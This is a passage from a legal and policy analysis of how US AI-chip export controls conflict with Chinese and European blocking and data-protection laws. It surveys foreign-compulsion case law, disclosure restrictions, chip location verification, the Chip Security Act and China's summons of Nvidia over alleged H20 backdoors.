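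Dollar sanctions worked on companies because almost every bank needs access to New York to clear dollars. The chip rules work only on companies that need American-designed processors or the equipment used to make them, so an operator that could buy adequate Chinese chips would have less to lose by defying them. INSTEX failed partly because it had to replace a payment system for a small amount of trade. An operator switching to Chinese suppliers only has to replace the hardware in one data centre, though today it would probably have to accept weaker chips.

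European companies are in a simpler position than those with Chinese subsidiaries, since EU law currently lets them follow the US chip rules. But Article 1 lets the Commission list the laws of any third country, so the EU could also block Chinese measures. China's May 2026 finding against the Commission's demands in the Nuctech investigation would be an obvious candidate. If the EU blocked it, a European bank with a branch in Shanghai would have to choose between a Chinese ban on giving the Commission information and a European ban on obeying the Chinese one.

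## Whether a ban under foreign law works as a defence

A company that cannot obey two governments at once may break one country's law and ask that country's court or regulator to excuse it because the other country's law left it no choice. Governments enforcing trade controls rarely accept this defence. It is more likely to succeed when a customer sues for breach of contract, but the result then depends mostly on the contract's terms and whether the judge respects the foreign law.

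### Foreign sovereign compulsion in US courts

US courts developed this defence, which they call foreign sovereign compulsion, in antitrust cases. In *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc.* (1970), the US District Court for the District of Delaware accepted it in full. Interamerican had rented a refinery in New Jersey to process cheap Venezuelan crude oil and sell the products abroad or to ships. In March 1960 Venezuelan officials summoned two oil producers and told them that no more oil was to reach Interamerican. The government disliked the company's low prices and one of its shareholders, who had served an earlier junta. The producers stopped supplying Interamerican, which sued them for three times its losses, alleging an illegal boycott.

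The judge dismissed the suit. Venezuela could stop a disobedient producer from exporting oil, so the producers had no real choice. He reasoned that without the defence, American companies abroad would have to "choose one country or the other in which to do business". Interamerican argued that the order was invalid under Venezuelan law because officials had not put it in writing or published it, but the judge held that an American court may not review how a foreign government uses its powers at home. He did think it important that the producers had not procured the order. He distinguished a 1962 Supreme Court case in which Canadian law permitted the conduct but did not require it.

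A defendant therefore needs a real order from the foreign government and a real penalty for disobeying it. The conduct must also take place on that government's territory. Under their 2017 guidelines, the US antitrust agencies accept the defence only for conduct that a company can normally carry out entirely within the foreign state, as the Venezuelan producers could when they withheld oil.

### Why blocking laws did not help in Brodie

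Bro-Tech, a Pennsylvania company that traded as Purolite, made resins for purifying water. Prosecutors accused it of selling the resins to Cuba through intermediaries from 1992, partly from Philadelphia and partly from a British affiliate. They also charged its owners, Stefan and Donald Brodie, and James Sabzali, a Canadian who had managed its sales in Canada. The defendants argued that Canadian, British and EU blocking laws made it an offence to comply with the US embargo and therefore compelled the sales.

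In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania refused to dismiss charges over trade with Cuba. Judge McLaughlin knew of only two cases in which a court had applied the doctrine of foreign sovereign compulsion, and neither was criminal. Her most damaging point for companies today was that the blocking laws did not require anyone to sell to Cuba. They prohibited a company from refusing Cuban business because of the embargo, but left it free to refuse for any other reason.

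The judge in Brodie also saw no real threat of punishment. The defence could not name a single prosecution under the blocking laws, and she thought one would be difficult to bring because a government would have to prove why a company had not done something. In both earlier cases (the other, from 1958, concerned Swiss bank records), the foreign government had acted specifically against the defendant.

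The timing of the defendants' sales also weakened their case. Bro-Tech began selling to Cuba in March 1992. The defendants said a memorandum against shipping to Cuba had triggered the blocking laws, but Stefan Brodie allegedly sent it a year later. The judge declined to assume that their motive had then changed from profit to fear of prosecution in Canada. It was also unclear whether the laws covered them. Until 1996 the Canadian order bound only companies, and by the time Canada extended it to managers, Sabzali was moving to the United States. The British act exempted foreigners for what they did outside Britain.

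The defendants' other argument was comity, the principle that courts should limit their own reach out of respect for other states. The judge applied a ten-factor test, including the degree of conflict between the laws and the effect on foreign relations, and concluded that the factors weighed against the defendants. She found merit in the government's argument that the executive had already considered foreign relations when it decided to prosecute. Canada had objected only to a possible prosecution of Sabzali's successor.

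In April 2002 a jury convicted Sabzali and the two owners. The Christian Science Monitor's *US to firms trading with Cuba* called Sabzali the first foreign national convicted under the Trading with the Enemy Act and reported a public outcry in Canada. The judge later ordered a new trial for him because of the prosecutors' conduct, and in 2004 he pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. The Brodies said a law firm partner had told them the compulsion doctrine would protect them. According to Export Law Blog, such advice would have been problematic if it relied only on blocking statutes, since some US courts require a foreign order compelling the specific acts.

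### US regulators and recent rulings

Under section 734.12 of the EAR, complying with either the EAR or a foreign law does not excuse a company from complying with the other. BIS thus accepts that the two can conflict but gives the company no relief. The EAR's antiboycott rules forbid Americans to join certain foreign boycotts of friendly countries, but let Americans living in a boycotting country obey its law in their activities there. The chip controls have no comparable exception for blocking laws.

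US sanctions officials take a similar position. Secretary of State Rubio warned companies against obeying China's order on the five refiners and made no exception for legal compulsion. Companies have had more success asking for permission, as BAWAG did when it obtained a US licence to keep its Cuban customers.

The most encouraging recent decision for companies came in a private antitrust case. American buyers of vitamin C had won about $147 million from Chinese manufacturers for fixing export prices. MOFCOM told the US courts that Chinese law had required the manufacturers to coordinate their prices. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that judges should consider such statements respectfully but need not accept them as conclusive. In August 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that Chinese law had compelled the conduct and ordered the case dismissed on comity grounds. The manufacturers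 had acted in China under Chinese pricing rules, and the US government was not trying to punish them for breaching a security control.

Companies relying on the European blocking statute have had less success. *The Legacy of the Libertad Act* (2019) points out that a company that stays out of a Helms-Burton suit for fear of breaching the statute risks a default judgment. Iberostar's Florida case was paused to allow for the European procedure, but in 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit set the pause aside because it had no definite end.

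### Fruehauf and the loss of American control

European courts have more often considered the reverse argument, that American law prevented a company from performing its contract. Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy* summarises an early dispute of this kind. The French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers from Fruehauf-France for export to China, which was then under a US embargo. Americans owned most of Fruehauf-France, and the US Treasury pressed the parent company in Detroit to have the order cancelled.

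The French minority went to court, and a commercial court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965. The judges relied on the interests of the French company, since breaking the contract would have exposed it to heavy damages, harmed its reputation and endangered more than 600 jobs. The US Treasury then dropped the matter because the American majority no longer controlled the company.

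The appointment helped the American parent as well as the French customer. The parent could now say that it was unable to stop the sale, a much stronger position than saying that French law discouraged it from trying. But the dispute caused political trouble for American investors. *Foreign Investment in France* (1968) reports that the French government sent diplomatic notes after the ruling, and that one writer considered the case a main reason for France's stricter screening of foreign investment in 1965 and 1966.

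### The Soviet pipeline dispute

In the 1980s, Washington applied similar pressure to many more companies. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan responded on 29 December with measures against the Soviet Union that stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a 3,500-mile gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The controls cut off General Electric rotors for the pipeline's turbines, but European manufacturers already had some rotors and a French company had a licence to make more (Perlow, 1983, *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*).

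On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign companies that made the equipment under American licences. The new rules applied even to contracts these companies had already signed. The Commerce Department estimated that they affected about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries. Britain's John Brown Engineering had a turbine contract worth $104 million, and Italy's Nuovo Pignone had one worth $700 million.

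European governments then made compliance with the US rules difficult. On 22 July the French prime minister's office announced that French companies must honour their pipeline contracts. On 2 August Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid John Brown and three other companies to comply with the American embargo, though it did not order them to deliver. France went further on 23 August, when it requisitioned the services of Dresser-France, a subsidiary of the Dallas company Dresser Industries, and ordered it to finish and deliver its compressors.

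On 26 August, French police supervised the loading of the compressors onto a ship bound for the Soviet Union. That afternoon the US Commerce Department barred Dresser-France from any transaction involving American goods or technical data. Brunsvold and Bagarazzi (1983), in *Licensing Impact of Foreign Policy Motivated Retroactive Reexport Regulations*, list similar orders against France's Creusot-Loire on the same day, John Brown on 9 September, and the German companies AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann on 5 October. Italy's state-owned Nuovo Pignone also received one. Reagan soon limited the orders to oil and gas equipment and technology. Even so, the Commerce Secretary estimated that they would cost Dresser-France, Creusot-Loire, John Brown and Nuovo Pignone between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years.

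Dresser-France had about as strong a claim of compulsion as a company could have, because the government of the country where it made and shipped the goods had sent it a written order by name. The Commerce Department still punished it within days. Dresser challenged this in court and before the department, but Perlow saw almost no chance of a quick or adequate ruling. The department could cut off supplies in an afternoon, while a judge might need months to decide whether the French order excused the company.

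Diplomacy ended the dispute. On 13 November 1982 Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced a "substantial agreement" with the Europeans to restrict credit to the Soviet Union and to buy no more Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. Three hours later the French foreign ministry said France was not a party to it. France wanted the United States to withdraw the controls as illegal, while Reagan needed to show that he had got something in return for lifting them.

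### The Sensor ruling

Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell a French company geophones (devices that detect vibrations in the ground) for delivery to the Soviet Union. It refused to deliver them because of the American rules of June. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, decided on 17 September 1982, the district court in The Hague ordered it to deliver them.

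According to Brunsvold and Bagarazzi, the court rejected Sensor's claim of force majeure, the rule that excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents performance. The court accepted that a Dutch judge may sometimes give effect to another country's mandatory rules if the contract has a close enough link to that country. It then considered whether international law allowed the United States to impose its rules, and found that the nationality principle did not appear to justify them because Sensor was a Dutch company, whoever owned it. The court also rejected arguments based on US security and on effects within the United States.

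The European Community (1982) had made similar objections in formal comments to Washington on 12 August, which Voetelink (2022) summarises in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*. The Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, that an American shareholder does not make a European company American, and that the United States had adopted the rules for foreign policy reasons, not to protect its security. It also objected to contracts in which foreign buyers promised to follow US export rules, which it considered a misuse of freedom of contract.

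These objections apply only partly to the remote access rule, which is based on national security and the chips' American technology rather than on who owns the data centre. Voetelink agrees that goods have no nationality, but thinks national security may justify some controls on sensitive items. He also argues that foreign buyers often accept US rules voluntarily by signing certificates about who will use the goods. An operator that signed such a certificate would have a better answer to the reasoning in the Sensor case than the company had. But whether international law allows the chip controls remains unsettled, and a Dutch judge could still find that it does not.

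### Contract claims since 2020

Later Dutch rulings have followed Sensor in refusing to treat foreign sanctions as an automatic excuse. Tehran Bureau's *Dutch court finds "force majeure" argument inadmissible* describes a 2017 contract for the Dutch company Pipe Survey International to inspect pipelines in Iran. The company suspended the work after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018. On 1 April 2020 a Rotterdam court held that the risk of US sanctions did not by itself amount to force majeure.

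Dutch judges treat the law of their own legal system differently from foreign law. In a dispute over dredging for a Russian gas terminal, a Dutch court accepted that a Russian subsidiary of the Dutch group Boskalis could end its contract because continuing would have breached EU sanctions, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court backs contract termination over Russian sanctions*.

English courts have focused on what the parties agreed. In *Lamesa Investments v Cynergy Bank* (2020), a British bank had borrowed £30 million from a company linked to a Russian businessman whom the United States later sanctioned. The loan agreement allowed the bank to withhold payment to comply with a "mandatory provision of law". The Court of Appeal held that this phrase covered US secondary sanctions, though they did not directly forbid a British bank to pay, so the bank did not have to pay interest while the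 sanctions lasted.

Singapore's Court of Appeal read a sanctions clause strictly in *Kuvera Resources v JPMorgan Chase Bank* (2023). The bank had refused to pay on letters of credit because its internal list linked a ship to Syria. The court held that the bank had to pay because the clause applied only if the ship was actually under sanctions, which the bank had not shown. A data centre operator that cancels a contract merely because it suspects a customer has a Chinese parent company could lose for the same reason.

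### How a Chinese court would treat the American excuse

A Chinese court would probably be less receptive to this defence than a European one. China's Civil Code excuses a party if an event it could not foresee, avoid or overcome prevented performance. A company that signed a contract before November 2026 could argue that it did not foresee the remote access rule, but the customer would answer that the company could still have supplied the service and chose to protect its American business instead. The company would have a better argument if its suppliers had withdrawn hardware or software the service needed. Chinese law does not require a party to do the impossible, though the customer might still claim damages.

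Choosing foreign law in the contract would not necessarily help. Chinese courts apply China's mandatory rules whatever law the parties choose, and they can refuse to apply foreign law that would harm the public interest. A judge could well treat Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law as one of these mandatory rules, and the article makes no exception for a company that another government threatened to punish.

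Under the Blocking Rules of 2021 and Decree 835 of 2026, a company can get permission in advance to comply with American rules. One that complies first and explains the pressure later is not protected, even if it is a foreign operator that could not have applied for permission. The suits that courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted in early 2026 may show how much weight judges will give to a defendant's inability to apply.

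### An operator with a Chinese tenant

Suppose BIS refuses a licence to the Malaysian operator in the earlier example, which has 1,000 H200 chips and a Shenzhen customer. If the operator keeps the customer and BIS takes action against it, a Chinese ban on obeying the US rule would be a poor defence. Under the reasoning in Brodie, the ban would not compel the operator to provide the service, since the operator could still end the contract for commercial reasons. An individual order under Decree 835 would come closer to compulsion, because it would name the company and carry penalties, but it would still only forbid compliance with the US rule. The chips are also in Malaysia, so the operator could not claim that China had compelled conduct on Chinese territory.

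If the operator obeys BIS and cancels, its legal position depends on where the customer sues:

- In the United States, or under a contract governed by New York law, the US rule is part of the applicable law. A court would be unlikely to order a service that the rule prohibits or to award damages for stopping it.
- In Singapore or Malaysia, courts would probably look first at the contract, and English cases such as Lamesa may influence them. Without a clause covering US export controls the operator is exposed, because Malaysian law does not forbid it to serve the customer.
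- In the Netherlands, the operator would have to distinguish its case from Sensor by relying on the security purpose of the rule and on any commitments it made when it bought the chips. If the EU ever listed the rule in its blocking statute, the Bank Melli judgment would also apply.
- In China, the operator should expect to lose unless performance had become impossible.

Fruehauf offers the customer limited help because the Paris court protected the interests of the French company, which needed to keep its contract and its reputation. A data centre company might serve its own interests best by dropping a customer if keeping that customer meant losing access to new American chips. A French judge following the 1965 reasoning could then allow the company to drop the customer.

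### Why the defence disappoints companies

US courts have excused conduct compelled by a foreign government mainly in private antitrust suits, and after Brodie, companies that rely on blocking laws in export control or sanctions cases have little chance of success. European courts excuse a company from performing a contract when their own law forbids performance or the contract itself releases the company, but they do not readily accept US pressure as a sufficient reason. In China, a company that needs to comply with US law must seek official permission first, where it can.

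Companies tend to overrate the defence because they feel trapped, but courts ask whether the foreign law required the particular act. If a blocking law lets a company refuse a customer on other grounds, a judge can find that there was no true conflict. A company that obeyed a blocking law by continuing to serve its customer will also struggle to prove that it acted from fear of a fine and not for profit.

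A company can strengthen its defence by asking both governments for permission before it acts and keeping the refusals. In the Swiss case, the US Supreme Court expected a party caught between two laws to make a good-faith effort to comply with American law, and noted that such a party was well placed to ask its own government to relax its law. A written refusal from MOFCOM or BIS would not guarantee success, but it would be better evidence of compulsion than a statute that officials have never enforced.

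## Laws that stop customer and chip data from reaching foreign governments

A company that gets a US licence to keep its Chinese customer avoids conflicting laws on whether to refuse that customer. It may still face conflicting laws on disclosure, because the licence application describes the customer to a foreign government. China and the European Union both restrict such disclosures. Unlike blocking statutes, their data laws can apply without anyone first naming the foreign measure. Whether they apply depends on what a record contains, where it is stored and which company sends it.

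### What a provider would have to send

The most detailed disclosure duty in the current chip rules concerns sales of H200-class chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an American exporter that wants case-by-case review has to collect information from the Chinese buyer and pass it to BIS:

- The buyer describes the KYC procedures it uses to keep out military users and other forbidden parties, and its physical security.
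- If the buyer rents out computing power, it lists every intended remote user that is located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. For a data centre in China this means nearly all its customers.
- The exporter verifies that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to a user the application did not disclose, unless BIS authorises it.

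BIS intends to check this information routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate". An application without the certification faces a presumption of denial. An operator seeking a licence under the November remote access rule would presumably have to give at least the customer's name, its ultimate parent and the amount of computing power. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have added payment details, internet addresses and reports on large training runs.

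Different laws cover each of these items:

| Item | If the record is stored in mainland China | If a provider holds it in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's company name, address and parent | Data Security Law, Article 36 | Data Act, Article 32, if disclosure would breach another EU or national law |
| Names and identity documents of owners, directors and account managers | Article 36, and Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including Article 48 |
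| Payment details and internet addresses | Article 36, and Article 41 if they identify a person | GDPR if they identify a person |
| Computing power used, and when | Article 36 | Data Act, Article 32, on the same condition |
| Type of work, training data and model weights | Article 36, with stricter export rules for "important data" | Data Act, with trade secret law as the likely conflict; GDPR for any personal data |

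A provider that reports only a company's name and usage avoids most personal data law. If it must prove who ultimately owns the customer, it usually needs the names of individuals, and those names are covered by the stricter rules on personal data.

### China's approval requirement

China's legislature adopted the Data Security Law on 10 June 2021, the same day as the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China to provide data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies the same ban to personal information. The authorities may approve a request under a treaty or on the basis of equality and reciprocity.

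A company that breaches Article 36 ordinarily receives a warning and may be fined 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and officials can close the business. Serious breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

The ban covers any data, however trivial, but only if a foreign judicial or law enforcement body receives it. BIS may or may not count as one when it processes a licence application. Its agents investigate smuggling and its officials impose fines, but reviewing a voluntary application is closer to administration. The Chinese term for law enforcement commonly includes administrative agencies, so a cautious company would assume that BIS is covered.

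The H200 procedure creates a further uncertainty because the Chinese buyer gives its customer list to an American exporter, which then gives it to BIS. Read literally, Article 36 does not cover the first step, since the exporter is a private company. A Chinese regulator could still argue that the buyer knew the list would go to BIS and used the exporter to deliver it. The buyer could ask for approval, but neither law sets a deadline or specifies which office handles a request from an export control agency.

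Stored data is also hard to define. Neither law specifies how it applies when copies of the same record exist in Shanghai and Singapore. Companies generally understand the rules to cover the mainland but not Hong Kong, which has its own privacy law. A Malaysian operator that collects a Shenzhen customer's documents in Malaysia and keeps them there is outside Article 36 when it reports to BIS. The customer's legal position is weaker if it sent the documents from Shenzhen knowing they were meant for BIS.

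China has also made it harder to find out from abroad who owns a Chinese company. Since about 2022, several commercial databases that compile Chinese company records have restricted foreign users. A seller that cannot search these records depends more on information the customer provides.

### The European rules

The GDPR protects information about living people and applies to companies established in the EU wherever they store the data. Under Article 48, a foreign court's judgment or a foreign authority's decision demanding personal data can be recognised or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article still allows transfers abroad on the regulation's other grounds.

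Under the GDPR, a provider needs both a legal basis for handling the data and a ground for transferring it. A duty under American law does not count as a "legal obligation" that justifies handling the data, because the GDPR recognises only duties under EU or national law, so the provider would have to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's rights. Exceptions allow transfers for legal claims and for important public interests that EU or national law recognises, but regulators interpret them narrowly, and they suit occasional transfers better than monthly reports. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

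The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, extends similar protection to non-personal data. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if the disclosure would conflict with EU or national law. The provider therefore has to identify another law that the disclosure would break, such as one protecting a customer's trade secrets. A customer's training data would almost certainly be secret enough to qualify, but a record that it rented 500 chips in March may not be.

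Where such a conflict exists and no international agreement covers the demand, the provider may comply only if the demand is reasoned, proportionate and specific, for example tied to particular suspects or infringements. A court in the foreign country must also be able to review the provider's objections and take account of interests that EU law protects. Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum data and must normally tell the customer first. A criminal warrant for one account could pass this test. A standing duty to report every Chinese-headquartered customer would probably fail because it is not specific.

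The US Stored Communications Act also generally bars American providers from giving foreign governments the contents of customers' communications. Exceptions include disclosures under agreements with particular countries.

### Reports by a parent and by its subsidiary

Suppose an American cloud company's Chinese subsidiary signs up a customer and stores the contract in Shanghai, where the subsidiary is based. If the subsidiary emails the contract to BIS, Article 36 applies directly, because an organisation in China has given data stored in China to a foreign agency.

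If the American parent sends BIS a copy it already holds in Virginia, Article 36, read literally, does not apply, because the sender and the copy are both outside China. China's ordinary rules on exporting data still govern how the copy reached Virginia. Depending on the type and amount of data, the subsidiary may have needed an official security assessment, a standard contract or a certification. Since 2024, small transfers of non-sensitive personal information have been exempt. The rules also apply if the contract stays on the Shanghai server and the parent reads it from abroad, because Chinese regulators treat remote access as an export.

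Timing also matters. A parent company that receives all customer contracts for billing can give a business reason for having them, but one that asks for a single contract the day after a BIS inquiry looks as if it is collecting evidence for a foreign authority.

European regulators follow similar reasoning. In June 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy authorities, published guidelines on Article 48 of the GDPR. They cover cases where a foreign parent company receives a demand from its own government and asks its European subsidiary for the data. The subsidiary's transfer to the parent needs its own justification under the GDPR, so routing the request through the parent does not avoid the law's restrictions.

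This separation makes little difference under American law. A US court can order a company to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and a parent usually controls its subsidiary's files. The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies the same principle to communications providers, which must comply with valid US demands for data wherever they store it. Letting a Chinese subsidiary keep the only copy may therefore reduce the parent's legal risk under Chinese law but increase it in American courts.

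### American courts and foreign secrecy laws

The leading US case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987). People injured when a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa in 1980 sued two French state-owned manufacturers and asked for documents. The manufacturers objected that the plaintiffs had to use an international convention on gathering evidence, and that a French law made it a crime to give commercial or technical documents to foreign litigants. The Supreme Court held that the convention was optional and that the French law did not deprive an American judge of the power to order the documents produced.

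Judges must still weigh the competing interests. The Court referred to five considerations: how important the documents are to the case, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether the requesting party can obtain it another way, and which country's important interests would suffer more. Lower courts often also consider the hardship the company faces and whether it acted in good faith.

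Chinese companies have fared badly under the test. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), a Beijing company refused to reveal its assets to a creditor because Chinese officials had ordered it not to, citing state secrecy law. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit accepted that the company faced real hardship but upheld a contempt fine of $10,000 a day, partly because the company could have avoided the problem by paying its debt.

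*In re Sealed Case* (2019) arose from a US investigation of a Hong Kong front company that had allegedly moved more than $100 million for North Korea. Prosecutors demanded records from three Chinese banks. Two had branches in the United States and received grand jury subpoenas. The third had no American branch, but it held correspondent accounts, which let a foreign bank make dollar payments through an American one. Prosecutors demanded its records under a Patriot Act power that covers foreign banks with such accounts.

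The banks argued that Chinese law forbade them to hand over the records directly and that Washington should request them through its legal assistance agreement with Beijing. The trial judge held the banks in contempt and fined each one $50,000 a day, but suspended the fines during the appeal. On 30 July 2019 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld her ruling. The judges gave great weight to the American interest in stopping North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. They also accepted the prosecutors' evidence that China had a poor record of answering requests for legal assistance, and doubted that Beijing would severely punish banks in which the Chinese state held stakes. Because the proceedings were sealed, the opinion does not show whether the banks later produced the records.

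A bank fined $50,000 a day by a US court would owe $18.25 million after a year. The highest fine for breaching Article 36 of China's later Data Security Law is about $700,000, so a company comparing only those two fines would obey the US court. But Beijing can add other penalties. The American judges would also have less reason to doubt Chinese enforcement if China fined a company for obeying a US order.

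Congress then strengthened the prosecutors' position with the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which let them subpoena records of any account at a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States. Under the act, a court cannot cancel or narrow such a subpoena solely because it conflicts with foreign secrecy law.

Newer Chinese data laws have not changed the pattern. In *Cadence Design Systems v. Syntronic* (2022), a software piracy case, a Chinese defendant cited the Personal Information Protection Law when asked to send computers from China for inspection. A federal magistrate judge in California ruled that the law's exception for legal obligations covers obligations under American law, and ordered the company to send the computers.

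European judges have not been much more receptive to companies that say Chinese law prevents them from cooperating with a European investigation. In August 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the European Commission's demands for Nuctech's emails, although the company argued that handing over data held in China would breach Chinese law. China's Justice Ministry later used Decree 835 to forbid compliance with the Commission's demands, so companies could no longer treat the risk as theoretical.

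These cases concern orders, which a company can challenge before a judge. Most chip reporting works through licences, and no court weighs French or Chinese interests when BIS rejects an incomplete application. A Chinese buyer that withholds its customer list to comply with Article 36 faces no American fine, but it doesn't get the H200s. The court cases would become relevant again if BIS demanded records of an earlier sale from an American exporter.

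### Chips that report their own location

A chip's maker could check where the chip is without anyone sending customer records. In the usual method, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The signature proves which chip replied. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

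Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of it. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make the signal travel faster. A relay beside the server does not help, because the message still has to travel to the real chip and back.

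A slow answer doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not from Singapore, which is just across a narrow strait. The method would also fail if someone extracted the secret key and put it in a device near the server.

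Location checks address smuggling but not remote access. The 1,000 H200s in Malaysia would pass every check even while a customer in Shenzhen was using them. The checks can therefore supplement KYC duties on operators but not replace them.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does something similar. Nvidia describes it as a small program on the host computer that streams chip data to the company's cloud service and checks the chips' integrity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the system uses this data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

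On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites in person. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips.

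A private contract can thus lead to data transfers that no law yet requires. A European neocloud would send technical records about its machines to an American company, and the software can track processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Most of these records contain no personal data. But a neocloud covered by Article 32 of the Data Act should know what Nvidia would do if officials asked for the records, and whether they reveal anything about a customer's work. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) discusses what tenants of such clouds should clarify.

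### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would require covered chips to have a location verification mechanism before export, within 180 days. Licence holders would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or found somewhere other than its licensed location. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would instead require the Commerce Department to issue standards for chip security mechanisms.

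The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the chip security bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro smuggling indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which he recalled the company's representatives responding, "yeah, of course we can do this". They had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A few weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes his account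 easier to believe, at least for software that the customer has to install.

The bill allows three ways to verify where chips are: inspecting facilities, having companies attest to the locations, or having the chips respond to location signals. Only the last relies on a function in the chip itself, which could affect how China reacts.

The Chip Security Act, as Faisal describes it, would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track where exported AI chips are or monitor their inventories of them. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Congressional leaders planned to attach it to the annual defence bill with two other chip measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that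 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. Faisal described Scott's approval as the last the sponsors needed and expected the text within days.

### The summons over the H20

China reacted before any such law existed. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for the Chinese market to fit within US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip and submit supporting documents.

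The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), it referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down chips was already mature. The statement did not name the experts or describe any flaw found in an H20.

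Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company's chips have no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Within weeks, however, news outlets reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had told suppliers to pause work on it.

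Nvidia has since tried to distinguish locating a chip from controlling it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU* reported that Nvidia again dismissed claims of "kill switches" when it confirmed its location software. China has also shifted its position. In January 2026 it allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner, which described Beijing as balancing its need for AI chips against support for domestic ones. Faisal reported that by December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, though it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the latest quarter.

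Beijing's security objection is therefore difficult to separate from its industrial policy. A warning about back doors gives Chinese companies a reason to buy local chips, and officials seem able to relax it when they need Nvidia's. The worry is still reasonable, because a foreign power gains useful information if it can locate a rival's chips, and members of the US Congress were openly asking for that ability when the regulator acted.

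### Why one feature can be required and forbidden

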